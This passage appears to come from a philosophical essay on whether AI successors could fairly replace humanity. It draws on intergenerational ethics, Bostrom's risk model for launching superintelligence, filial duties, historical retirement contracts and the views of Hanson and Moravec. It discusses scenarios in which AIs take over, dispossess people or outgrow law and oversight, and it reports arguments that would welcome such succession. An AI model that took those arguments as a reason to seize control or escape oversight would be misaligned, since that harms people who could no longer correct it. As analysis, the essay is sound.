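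Harris then looks for an acceptable way of doing this and finds none. Some doctors and philosophers hold that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings" of about 70 years, after which others should come first for scarce treatment. Harris points out that people have used this idea to ration care, never to justify killing. But healthy people who don't age won't need care that a society could withhold, so the society would have to kill them. Programming their cells to start ageing again at a set date would be no better, because that amounts to giving them a delayed poison. He also rejects the picture of life as a race with a finishing line, since Nelson Mandela, for example, had already had his 70 years when he walked out of prison.

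*Life extension and the burden of mortality* (2014) weighs Kass's arguments against Harris's criticisms and concludes that Kass has said nothing substantial against longer lives. MacLean is closer to Kass. He imagines two worlds with equal, constant populations, one in which everybody lives 80 healthy years and one in which everybody lives 100. Over a long period, more people live in the first world, and he prefers it because young people and immigrants bring more to a culture than extra pensioners would. He would spend no public money on extending a normal lifespan, but he also says plainly that we don't kill people to make room for others.

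Han and de Magalhães take the other side in *The ethics case for longevity science* (2026). They argue that actual people come before hypothetical ones, so if a population had to shrink, it would be better to have fewer births than to withhold medicine from the living. They also object that relying on death to clear out old ideas treats it as a policy tool, when elections and term limits could serve the same purpose. De Magalhães works for one longevity company and advises others, so he has an interest in the answer, but term limits do already remove people from office while they are alive.

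None of these writers discusses AI successors, but it matters here that none of them wants to kill the old. At most, they think the old owe the young their posts, some influence and perhaps first call on scarce medical care. If an AI took over from a 68-year-old professor, she would give up no more than a younger colleague might ask of her. If the AI also took the younger colleague's post, the need for new blood could no longer justify it, because that colleague is the new blood. She would lose the post in mid-life, before she had the years in it that the professor stepped aside to give her.

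### Taking turns

Rules that treat people differently by age often seem fair when the same rules by race or sex would not. The American philosopher Norman Daniels explains this in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) by looking at whole lives. A law that stops children voting affects everyone for the same years, whereas a law that stops women voting leaves each woman worse off for as long as she lives. Because everyone ages, Daniels treats the young and the old as stages of one life and asks how a prudent person would spread a fair share of care, work and income across them. She might accept less spending on her treatment at 90 in return for better care at 30.

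This works only if everyone passes through each stage and the rules last long enough for everyone to get a turn. Ordinary succession more or less meets both conditions. A girl of 15 has little say in how the world is run, but she can expect to have more at 45 and to give some of it up at 75.

Nothing similar holds between humans and AI, because nobody starts out human and becomes an AI in middle age, unless mind uploading turns out to work. A rule that gave AIs the important decisions would therefore be more like a rule about sex than one about age, because humans would be disadvantaged by it for life. A takeover would also interrupt the existing turn-taking among humans. If it came in fifteen years, the girl would lose her turn at 30, after waiting through her powerless years, while her mother, at 60, would already have had hers.

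A defender of AI successors could answer that AIs might be better at the job. That could justify giving them the work, as we give surgery to surgeons. But this is an argument from ability, and the fairness of taking turns does not support it.

Dan Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that AIs face something like ageing. The most advanced AI today will be outdated tomorrow, so an AI that approves of discarding weaker predecessors approves of a rule that its own successors could apply to it. Other AIs might also distrust a partner that drops anyone who becomes weak. This gives AIs a selfish reason to treat humans well, though Hendrycks admits that concern for reputation is rarely a complete deterrent. An AI might also distinguish between old AIs and humans, as people distinguish between their grandparents and their horses. And even if AIs were one day displaced themselves, humans wouldn't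 get a turn as the successors.

Shared stages of life may also help people recognise one another as equals. Michael Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, worries about a world in which the rich live to 160 and the poor to 80. A 30th or 50th birthday now means roughly the same thing to rich and poor people, and he thinks such common experiences make it easier to take a stranger's interests seriously. If being 50 meant middle age to one person and youth to another, the rich might come to see the poor as a different kind of creature. Blake considers this risk plausible but doesn't claim to have measured it. AI successors wouldn't share these stages of life with us, so something else would have to make them take our interests seriously.

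### People will also die without AI

The deprivation account can also favour an early takeover. It compares the life a person has with the life she could have had. If AI could give her centuries, dying at 85 without it deprives her of far more than we normally suppose.

Barnett makes this argument too, reasoning that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine, so in each year of delay people die whom it could have saved. He thinks someone who puts the risk of extinction above 50% has good reason to want delay, and that someone who puts it below about 15% would serve their own interests better by wanting AI sooner. He considers only people alive today in this argument.

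Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works the idea out in detail. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient is in danger either way, and about 170,000 people die every day as things stand. His simplest model goes like this:

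1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73 and rounding.
2. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. One divided by 0.0007 gives about 1,400 years.
3. Launching it carries a risk *x* that everyone dies at once.
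4. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97%.

More generally, let *S* be the years someone has left without AI, and let *L* now stand for the years she can expect if it goes well. If life is equally good in both cases, the break-even risk is

1 − *S*/*L*.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom has since said that the simple model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it leaves out much that he adds later.

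Bostrom's model also accounts for time, because some people would die while waiting for researchers to make AI safer. He finds that it is usually best to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, and that at higher risks the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years. Launching early is better when safety research is very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because the risk soon falls. In the model, never launching is best only when the risk is extreme and safety research makes almost no progress.

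The short delays follow from his assumptions. If people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 45%, so the chance of success has risen from 50% to 55%. That is a gain of a tenth, which outweighs losing 2.5% of the people. After about nine years the risk is down to about 20%, and another year raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5% that just balances the deaths.

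But real death rates depend on age. The 170,000 daily deaths come to under 0.8% of the world's population a year, less than a third of what the model assumes, because most people alive now are too young to be in much danger. In the model, 22% of them die within ten years, compared with 9% on the rounded schedule used earlier. With the more realistic death rates, waiting in the example above is worthwhile for about fifteen years instead of nine. This doesn't overturn Bostrom's argument, but it means that waiting does less harm than his delays suggest.

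His other refinements change how long people should wait before a launch. The wait should usually be longer if people care less about distant years, and shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better. Most people are also reluctant to risk the life they have for a longer one. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and allowing for this lengthens the wait again.

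Bostrom's favoured pattern is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He favours the pause because he assumes safety research will go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. If they learned little from studying it, or if competitors refused to pause, hurrying to that point would look much less attractive. If treatments for ageing were about to arrive without superintelligence, he thinks a 50-year wait might make sense, because most people could expect to live through it.

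### Aged 20 and aged 80

An average treats the whole world as one patient, but a student and her great-grandmother have very different amounts to lose. On the same rounded death rates, someone aged 20 has about 55 years left and someone aged 80 has about 8. The formula then gives these break-even risks:

| If AI goes well, it brings | Aged 20 (*S* = 55) | Aged 80 (*S* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years in all | 96% | 99.4% |
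| 20 years more than *S* | 27% | 71% |
| 5 years more than *S* | 8% | 38% |

In the top row, the results for the two ages look nearly the same because *L* is so large that it outweighs everything else. They differ more when the hoped-for benefit is smaller. If AI would add 20 healthy years to each life but carried a 50% risk of killing everyone, the 80-year-old would gain from launching it and the 20-year-old would lose.

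If waiting is an option, the student and her great-grandmother should want different things even when *L* is enormous. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would be 10% in ten years. About 98% of 20-year-olds live to 30, so the student's chance of both surviving and seeing AI go well is 88% (98% of 90%) if the launch is in ten years and 80% if it is now. She should want to wait. Only about 31% of 80-year-olds live to 90, so her great-grandmother's chance is 28% with the later launch and 80% with the earlier one, and she should want to launch now.

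Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that, other things being equal, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. He considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", that a person who has lived about 70 years gains little from living longer. This would favour waiting, because the young would have most of a life to lose. He rejects this view because he suspects that people confuse old age with the pain and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

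This doesn't fully answer MacLean, who compares a world of 80-year lives with a world of 100-year lives in which people are equally healthy. But MacLean has in mind another 20 years, or 50 at most. Over 1,400 years a person could start several careers and watch forests grow, and it is hard to believe that this would add nothing to her life.

The formula also leaves out most of what people care about besides their own survival. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but argues that care for the young favours delay and care for the old favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out within families. That argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and not the wish that there should be people after them. The dying patient in his analogy normally gets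 that wish, since everyone else survives if the operation fails.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and thinks most people would react with disbelief to the offer of a thousand years of life at such odds. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left the impersonal perspective for future work and that his models don't by themselves imply a policy. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish the case for haste while disowning it.

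Another omission is that the formula allows for only two results, a good life or immediate death, although AI could also leave people alive and dispossessed. If half of the good outcomes turned out that way, the value of *L* would depend on how well people lived during those years as well as how many years they had. The formula also compares amounts of life without accounting for who bears the risk and who benefits. A heart patient runs a risk for her own benefit, but the student in our example would run one largely for her great-grandmother's. Whether anyone may impose that risk on her is a question of consent, and it does not depend on the values of *S* and *L*.

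### Whether slow replacement is better

Suppose a profession has forty-year careers and AI fills each post as its holder retires. After forty years AI does all the work and nobody has lost a job. If the change takes four years instead, nine-tenths of the profession's members lose theirs. So a slower pace can spare many living people from displacement in mid-life. But it protects people who already have a place better than those still hoping for one, because a 15-year-old who wants to join the profession never gets in even if the change takes forty years.

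A slow change may also give people time to notice and stop it, and to teach their successors. But people may not notice a gradual loss of influence until it is too late to object, whereas a sudden loss might lead them to protest.

Hendrycks's theory, *Eigenism*, judges an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely each being is connected to whoever is judging. A community planning its future would give more weight to minds that share its history, projects and relationships. Traits that many minds share add little to each one's weight, so a trillion interchangeable AIs would add much less than one might expect from their number. Hendrycks therefore opposes flooding the world with unconnected AIs and thinks they should join society no faster than it can absorb them. Until then, on this view, people should limit what AIs can do on their own.

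Even here, though, pace matters only as a means to connection. Fifty years of people and AIs working together and getting to know one another would raise *c*, but it might fall if people spent those years slowly dropping out of the economy, a kind of gradual erosion that Hendrycks also counts as replacement. Someone who takes the impartial view will reject the weighting and ask why an isolated mind's happiness should be worth less because it has no friends among us. The theory gives people who value their own community a reason to go slowly only if they use the time to build connections with AIs.

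Harris's generational cleansing is a useful test because it is slow and orderly. Suppose people have stopped having children, and AI successors kill each person on their 70th birthday. The replacement takes 70 years, nobody dies young, and everyone can plan for the date. It is still a programme of killing, and raising the age to 200 would spread it over two centuries without making it any better. If the successors let people die naturally instead, the replacement would take about 50 years longer and involve no killing.

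## The years that parents and grown children share

A woman of 75 is usually weaker than her daughter of 45. The daughter earns more, moves faster and finds online banking easier. She may have a key to her mother's house and authority to sign for her. She could often take her mother's money or house easily. Most daughters never try, and many do a lot of unpaid work for their mothers. People who lived through an overlap with AI successors would be in something like the mother's position, so it matters why most daughters treat their mothers well and whether an AI would have the same reasons.

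### Who looks after whom

Pew Research Center's *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* surveyed 8,750 American adults in September 2025 and found that 10% considered themselves caregivers for a parent aged 65 or over. The share was 24% among people with a parent that old and 31% among those with a parent aged 75 or over. About half of these caregivers regularly did errands, housework or repairs, and around four in ten managed the parent's health care or finances. Only 16% regularly helped with things like washing and dressing. Of those who regularly helped in any of these ways, 39% said it was bad for their emotional wellbeing and 28% said it was good, but 56% thought it had helped their relationship with the parent.

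AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) gives a much larger total of 59 million Americans caring for an adult, but that includes people looking after someone other than a parent. Two-thirds of Americans think grown children have a responsibility to care for elderly parents who need it, according to a Pew figure quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Millennials are becoming caregivers for their aging parents*.

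Fewer children give money. Chen and Gok (2026), in *Does Giving Money to Your Parents Make You Less Financially Secure?*, found that 13% of American adults had ever given money to parents living elsewhere. The true share who support their parents is higher, because the survey left out the cost of having a parent move in. Need was the best predictor of giving. Children whose parents had the least wealth relative to their income were 7 percentage points more likely to give than children whose parents had the most.

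In Western countries, money mostly passes from parents to their grown children. *Gender and social class dynamics in intergenerational financial transfers among older adults* (von Saenger, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2025) used Swedish surveys from 2002 to 2021 and found that about one in four older parents gave money to their children or grandchildren, while very few received any. *Patterns and Correlates of Intergenerational Nontime Transfers* describes a tradition in China, especially in the countryside, of children giving money and time to their parents, though smaller households and migration may be weakening it.

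Old people in England's past did not usually depend on their children for support either. They rarely shared a house with married children who provided for them, according to Campop (2025), a blog by Cambridge historians of population. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, they made up at most a tenth of the population but between 50% and 80% of those receiving poor relief from the parish. Local taxes funded this relief, and Campop reports that a clear majority of people over 70 received it.

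So a grown child's main contribution is often to leave her parents' pension, savings and house alone. She also pays taxes that support other people's parents. Hands-on care matters a lot to those who need it, but at any one time most parents over 65 are not getting it from their children. AI successors could therefore treat people about as well as most children treat their parents, even if the AIs weren't especially loving, as long as they left people's property alone and the pensions kept arriving.

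### What grown children owe

Philosophers have mostly asked what children owe their parents beyond leaving them alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* sets out the main answers. On the *debt account*, children must repay the time, money and effort their parents invested in them, even if the parents don't need it or the children can't afford it. If billionaires spent $200,000 on their daughter's education, she would owe them $200,000. *Duties to Aging Parents* gives the usual objections. Much of what parents provide is their duty, and we don't normally owe people repayment for doing their duty. When parents do more than their duty, a small child has no chance to accept or refuse.

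Jane English concluded in 1979 that grown children, strictly speaking, owe their parents nothing. On her *friendship account*, they should do for their parents what they would do for friends, which depends on what the parents need, what the children can manage, and whether the two sides still care for each other. The billionaires' daughter should stay in touch and be kind to them, but she needn't pay for their old age. The main objection is that this duty is too easy to escape. The philosopher Simon Keller imagines someone explaining that he no longer looks after his parents because they had simply drifted apart. We might accept that explanation about an old schoolfriend, but it sounds dreadful about a mother. English accepted that the duties can end with the friendship.

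On the *gratitude account*, which draws on work by Fred Berger and Claudia Card, children owe their parents gratitude for their goodwill. This avoids one problem with treating what children owe as a debt, because a child can be grateful even for food and shelter that her parents had to provide, if they did it because they cared about her. But she owes no gratitude to parents who gave her every advantage purely to keep up the family's social standing. The philosopher Brynn Welch objects that people can't tell from the account what they should do, since gratitude might call for flowers, paying years of medical bills, or only a warm feeling.

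Keller's own proposal, the *special goods account*, is more definite. A special good is something that a parent can get from almost nobody except the child, or the child from almost nobody except the parent, such as regular contact with one's own daughter, or long-term care in a country where the state doesn't offer it. Keller thinks a child should provide a special good if the parent needs it, the child is able to provide it, and the parent has provided special goods to the child.

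Welch objects that Keller's account leaves out what the parent deserves. Keller says the duty belongs to a reciprocal relationship. If both sides need only have benefited at some time, a father who disowned his son for no good reason could still have a claim. If both must go on benefiting, a mother with dementia might lose hers because she can no longer give anything in return. Welch thinks instead that children owe special goods out of gratitude, so long as providing them doesn't destroy the respect between parent and child. This duty can be demanding. For example, a daughter may have to take a better-paid job if she could use it to cover her mother's care.

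If AIs can owe people anything, these accounts differ widely on what they owe. Gratitude looks unpromising as a basis, since companies build AIs largely to do work and make money, which is uncomfortably close to raising a child for the family's standing. If duties come from friendship, an AI would have them only while the friendship lasted. Keller's account could give AIs the most demanding duties, because if AI successors ran the farms and hospitals, people could get food and medicine from nobody else. But his account also requires the person in need to have done something special for the one who helps. A programmer who spent years training an AI might meet that condition, but a rice farmer in Laos who had never used one would find it much harder to claim what a parent is owed.

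The farmer doesn't need to be a parent to have a claim against robbery, though. Suppose a mother walked out when her daughter was two and never came back. The daughter may owe her no care on any of these accounts, but she still mustn't empty her mother's bank account, just as a stranger mustn't. So if the comparison between AIs and children fails completely, people would need some other argument for extra help, but the failure wouldn't entitle AI successors to treat them as they liked.

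### A farm in exchange for grain and a room

From the Middle Ages onwards, an ageing peasant in much of north-western Europe could make a contract to hand the farm to someone younger in return for food and lodging for life. In *The institution of retirement on Scanian estates in the nineteenth century*, Lundh and Olsson (2002) studied these contracts in Scania, the southernmost part of Sweden, comparing farmers who owned their land with tenants on large estates.

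A couple who own a farm might retire at about 60, when their son wants to marry. The son becomes head of the household, and a contract lists what he must provide for his parents. It might include grain, firewood or peat, grazing for a cow, a potato patch, nursing in illness and a decent burial. Each retired owner in the sample got an average of 5.6 barrels of unmilled grain a year. At about 165 litres a barrel, that is about two and a half litres a day. This is more than one person could eat, so the retired owners probably exchanged some of it for meat or milk.

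Retired farmers also got somewhere to live. When Per Truls and his wife retired on the Svaneholm estate at the end of the nineteenth century, the younger couple lengthened the farmhouse by five or six metres to make room for them. The parents had their own front door, a stove, an armchair and a spinning wheel. Many retired farmers kept working a small plot while they could, and only later depended entirely on the new farmer.

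The main handover therefore came while the parents were alive, on terms they had negotiated while they still held the farm. This also suited the son, who might otherwise have had to wait until both parents were dead to marry and run his own farm.

Putting these terms in writing protected parents who no longer owned the farm. In the Middle Ages, parents kept ownership of the land until they died, so they could take it back if the heir mismanaged it or failed to look after them. Under a law of 1734, ownership passed to the heir as soon as both sides signed the contract, and the parents' security then depended on its terms. They signed it before witnesses and registered it as a mortgage on the farm, so that if the heir sold the land, the buyer had to keep delivering the grain. If the heir broke the terms, the parents could still cancel the gift and reclaim the land.

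A written contract was also useful because relatives might quarrel or die. People in the towns of the Low Countries made similar agreements in the sixteenth century and earlier. Mette, a mother in Harderwijk, gave her property to her daughter in exchange for food, clothing and lodging, but the contract also provided for eight guilders a year in case they didn't get on. Other parents made sure they wouldn't be left living with a son-in-law if their daughter died. In Leuven, a widow named Yde took a man called Arnt to court for leaving her in want after she had given him her property. Her neighbours backed her up, and the court took the property away from him. An old man in the same town wanted to leave his nephew, a butcher, because he couldn't stand the smell of the slaughterhouse, but the court ruled that the nephew was looking after him properly.

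The protection was weaker for people with less to bargain with. Tenants in Scania retired at about the same age as owners, but they needed the estate owner's approval. On the estates Lundh and Olsson studied, retired tenant farmers received an average of between 1.6 and 3.1 barrels of grain. One estate owner cut the allowance in some contracts from four barrels to three. In 1801 a tenant called Jöns Tufwasson got no pension because he had farmed the place for only eight years and, in the inspector's opinion, had done it more harm than good. Labourers with no farm to exchange often had to keep working until they had to beg or rely on poor relief.

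The heirs could suffer as well. A villager recalled that the old couple at Eskilstorp, in north-eastern Scania, were entitled to 12,000 litres of rye a year, among other things, and lived so long that they ruined several owners in succession. The amount may be exaggerated, since it is about six times what two retired owners would normally have received. But estate owners did complain that farmers retired too early and left the young to pay for it.

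People today are like parents who still hold the farm, so they could in principle settle terms with AI successors before handing anything over. But a retired Scanian couple had a court stronger than their son and a farm he could give back. If AIs had spent twenty years rebuilding the world's economy to suit themselves, it is hard to see what returning it would involve, or whether people could still run it.

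### When the young turn on the old

Many old people have needed more protection than they got. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people aged 60 or over is abused in the community each year. This includes insults and neglect as well as theft and violence, and the abuser may be a spouse or carer rather than a child. Even so, the figure is high for something most people regard as shameful.

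Families have sometimes killed their old people or left them to die, especially when food was short. Ethnographers recorded Inuit groups abandoning old people in hard times, occasionally because the old people asked them to. The economist Edward Miguel studied a rural district in Tanzania where people killed supposed witches, mostly elderly women and often their own relatives. These killings about doubled in years of drought or flood, but other murders did not rise similarly. The killers gave witchcraft as the reason, but hunger was evidently a major cause.

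Power has been another motive. In 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb imprisoned his father, Shah Jahan, the emperor who built the Taj Mahal. Shah Jahan died in confinement eight years later. In 1995 the crown prince of Qatar took the throne while his father was abroad. The father spent years in exile but eventually came home and died at 84. Both sons could expect to inherit some power, and the crown prince was already the official heir. They didn't wait, perhaps because a throne is hard to share and a father can always choose another heir.

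These cases show that having raised a child at home isn't enough to keep a parent safe when food is short or no court can stop a prince, though they don't show that children are usually dangerous. An AI takeover might not involve any shortage, since AIs could make the world much richer, but it would resemble the palace cases more than the farmhouse ones if nobody were left who could overrule the AIs.

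### What protects the old, and whether AI would share it

Affection is probably the most important protection in ordinary families. A child spends her first years depending on people who could hurt her and mostly don't, and she becomes attached to them. By the time she is stronger than they are, the attachment is decades old. The philosopher Joseph Kupfer, criticising Jane English, adds that growing up under a parent's authority leaves habits of respect that last after the child leaves home.

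AIs also start out under people's control, but training an AI is not much like bringing up a baby, and there's no good reason to expect the same attachment by default. Van Belle's *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists moral principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold, and gives care for parents a "low" confidence rating. Van Belle suspects that this care developed because old people passed on knowledge in human societies, and thinks we shouldn't expect an AI to favour humanity for having created it. Van Belle acknowledges that the ratings are conjecture. Developers might still train an AI to care about people, as Barnett expects, but they can't easily tell real care from a good imitation while they are still the stronger party, which is when it would help to know.

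Children also expect to grow old. If a 45-year-old woman supported a law letting people seize their parents' houses, her children could use it against her in thirty years. This gives her a selfish reason to want the old to be safe, and is part of why Daniels thinks rules that treat age groups differently can be fair. An AI can't literally share this expectation, because it won't become an elderly human.

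An AI might expect a newer AI to replace it, though, and Hendrycks's selfish reason for treating humans well depends on that expectation. Van Belle calls a similar idea "recurprocity" and is highly confident of it, but it needs more support. A daughter's children see how she treats her mother, and the same laws will apply to all of them. An AI's successor might ignore how the AI treated humans. The AI might also avoid the problem by upgrading itself or by building a successor that protects only it. People could strengthen the incentive by putting outdated AIs and humans under the same rules, so that an AI couldn't weaken our protection without weakening its own.

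Old people are also safer because they have relatives. A neighbour who wanted to rob a woman of 75 would have to deal with her 45-year-old daughter. Since most old people have younger people on their side, the young rarely act as one group against the old. When the Nazi government began killing disabled patients, protests by families and clergy helped make Hitler officially stop the gassing in 1941. But this protection was far from complete, because doctors went on killing patients by starvation and injection.

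If AI successors were stronger than everybody, a person's relatives would be on the weak side too, and their objections would count for less. Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would unite against people, and it's a reasonable analogy that clever people don't unite against everyone else. But clever people also have parents, children and friends who are not especially clever. Rivalry among AIs would not be enough to protect people, who could easily be hurt in it. Some of the AIs would need to be loyal to particular people or to people in general. Disagreement among AIs wouldn't create that loyalty, but developers could try to build AIs that represent individuals, and such an AI might look after a person's interests somewhat as a powerful relative would.

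The law also protects aging parents, but it depends on the other protections. A son who steals from his mother faces police and courts stronger than he is. But people of working age run both, and as a group they could vote away old people's pensions or stop protecting their property. They mostly don't, partly because judges and police officers have parents too and expect to grow old themselves.

AIs would begin under existing law, and developers could train them to obey it. That leaves open whether property law would keep protecting people once AIs were stronger than they are. If AIs also took over judging and policing, keeping the same laws wouldn't be enough. The AIs would need their own reason to enforce those laws for people who could no longer force them to.

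### Fear of AI as an old quarrel between generations

Hanson has argued that people worried about AI have mistaken an ancient problem for a new one. He made the case in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers concerned about machine superintelligence, and *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces it in full. The argument runs like this:

1. Humanity's total power has grown throughout history, and the growth has sped up.
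2. Values have changed too, and have changed faster when power grew faster.
3. Lifespans have stayed the same or lengthened, so each person now sees more change in a lifetime.
4. Older people therefore share more of their lives with younger people who are more powerful than they are and whose values they dislike.
5. AI would widen both gaps, but it matters little whether the younger party is made of flesh or metal.

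Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that AIs might be better than us at everything and destroy what we value by accident. Hanson rewrites their passage, replacing the references to AI with "descendants". He says parents have always tried to pass on their values, with only modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon want to slow AI development until people can build AIs with exactly the right goals. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism", because somebody would have to stop every team that might build anything else. He doubts it would work and dislikes the power it would require, though he admits it belongs among the options.

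Some invented growth rates illustrate his point. If parents and children are 30 years apart and humanity's total power grows by 2% a year, it will be 1.8 times as large after one generation. At 10% a year it will be 17 times as large, and at 30% about 2,600 times.

When a society grows richer, though, its old people usually share the benefit. A woman of 75 can use antibiotics and a mobile phone just as her daughter can. Her daughter's advantage over her lies largely in health, energy and position, and it hasn't grown in step with the economy. People would benefit from an AI's abilities if it worked for them or traded with them, but living at the same time as it wouldn't make them as capable. So a conflict with AI could be worse than we would expect from the history of growth.

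The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment questions whether AIs should be called "descendants". We could call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our child, but we wouldn't then treat it like one, so Hanson would have to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The same writer rejects the suggestion that choosing an AI's values amounts to brainwashing. Developers who can build either a friendly AI or an unfriendly one determine what it will be like whichever they choose, and they are still responsible if they ignore the choice.

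A commenter on the post objects that people have often had different values from their ancestors but have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate them. Disagreeing with one's parents about which god to worship is very different from wanting to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. The commenter adds that if Hanson thinks AIs won't differ from us that much, the dispute is about facts, not philosophy.

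This objection seems right, though it could put more weight on desire. Adults in their prime have almost always been able to kill the people over 70 around them, even without a faster economy or better weapons. Mostly they haven't wanted to, and haven't expected their neighbours to let them get away with it. A growing gap in power may therefore matter less than Hanson suggests, and the question is whether AIs would have anything like the attachments and expectations that have restrained the young.

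The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's worries about control seriously but thinks he is too confident about how AIs would behave. Developers may train AIs to fit into human jobs, but that doesn't mean the AIs will have human values. Hanson also relies on laws and social pressure to keep AIs from murder, but these may not work if AIs hold most of the physical power.

Hanson's stronger point, in Carlsmith's view, is that human values would drift too. Even without AI, people ten generations from now might care about things that we would find horrifying or pointless even after thinking it over. If so, we have a reason to try harder to influence the future, but that does not make bad AI values more acceptable. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith answers that almost any beings would be glad of the process that gave them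 their values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering, so our gladness proves little.

Carlsmith also imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paper clips. If we push the boulder towards a different button that creates Bill, who has a conscience, we haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He concedes that this example is too simple to describe AI. Developers today alter a mind over a long period of training instead of creating a finished one at the press of a button, and the worry about brainwashing becomes more serious if somebody already exists who could be wronged.

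There is a middle ground between controlling all of a successor's values and controlling none of them. The retired farmers of Scania needed their sons-in-law to supply grain and fuel and to let them keep their living quarters, but not to share their religion or their opinions about drink. Parents and children have disagreed bitterly about nearly everything else and still lived on the same farm. If AI successors reliably left people alive and kept their agreements with them, existing people might be able to bear a good deal of difference in other values. Those differences would still matter to anyone who cares what the successors do with the world after those people have died.

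## Whether people could keep their property and their say beside stronger AI

A pensioner may live well even if her younger neighbours are better than her at every job in town, because her income doesn't depend on working and the neighbours produce plenty for her to buy. Several writers think people outcompeted by AI successors could live comfortably in a similar way. They disagree about what would keep the income coming when the AIs paying it are much stronger than the people receiving it.

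### Lowering the pension age to birth

The roboticist Hans Moravec did expect people to be outcompeted, and Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, set out how they might live afterwards:

1. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, and displaced workers earn a living by providing services to one another.
2. This works only while enough people still earn wages in the robot-run industries and spend them on services. As those jobs disappear, money piles up with the owners. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.
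3. The majority still have votes, and they use them to tax the robot industries.
4. The government pays out the money through the state pension system and lowers the pension age, bit by bit, towards birth.
5. Robots never get the vote. From then on, the main job of human voters is to protect their pensions.

Moravec admitted that the payments could be called something else, but he liked "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the human race. Shortly before, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair had asked him whether anyone could control the greed of the robot industries. Moravec said that international rules could make a robot company pay tax to the people of whatever country it settled in. He gave Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as examples of places where people already lived like this and "almost everybody is rich". That overlooks the migrant workers,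 who make up most of the population in both countries and have no citizen's share of the oil money. A universal pension would need a rule about who is eligible.

To make the companies pay, Moravec wanted to write company law and human rights into their software, so that they would not want to cheat. Law-abiding companies would act together against any that went wrong, and competition rules would split up any that grew too large. He saw little objection to denying very clever machines a vote, since engineers could build them to enjoy serving. The voters' power over the companies therefore depends mostly on the software. If the engineers got it badly wrong, voters could only hire some of the companies to fight the others.

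Moravec expected these rules to lapse beyond Earth. Companies would move research into space, where taxes were lower and energy was cheap. Some divisions would outlive their parent firms, and with no human customers or voters nearby, they would gradually redesign themselves until the built-in laws hardly mattered. People who wanted to enhance themselves past a set limit would have to move to space too, giving up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth in return for a severance payment. In space, anything that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be broken down for its materials. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who left Earth too late.

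Moravec also expected the space economy to grow faster than Earth's. The pensioners would then live next to an economy that was stronger than the companies supporting them and owed them nothing. He suggested that the companies could extend their policing to defending the planet, and that very long-lived beings would want a reputation for decency. He may be right about reputation, but it would protect people much less than the arrangement he had designed for Earth.

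### Choosing a country to retire to

Robin Hanson, the economist who regards AIs as our descendants, would rely on ordinary law to protect people living alongside stronger AI. In 2009 he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, and most chose weak, stupid, short-lived ones. Experts at a workshop around the same time would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson argued that both groups should have focused on law instead.

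Hanson thinks that living among vastly more capable AIs would be like retiring abroad. If you had to leave your country for good, you would probably want a place with demand for your skills, cheap goods and little danger of being robbed or killed. You probably wouldn't choose it because its inhabitants were weak or shared your values. If you were retiring, your skills would matter less, but you would still want law-abiding neighbours. Hanson accepts that the neighbours' values matter a little, since they might crowd your favourite hiking trail or, if they could vote, change the laws you depend on. But he thinks that if AIs kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, our retirement income should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that trade, contracts and treaties have long kept the peace between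 people who look, talk and act differently.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that sharing values would still be far better in principle. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be better if the economy wanted above all to please you. Hanson can grant this and still say that obeying the law is easier to ask for. A reader of the original post raised a more awkward objection, that the law would have to stop any one party from gathering all the power, which it has often failed to do among humans.

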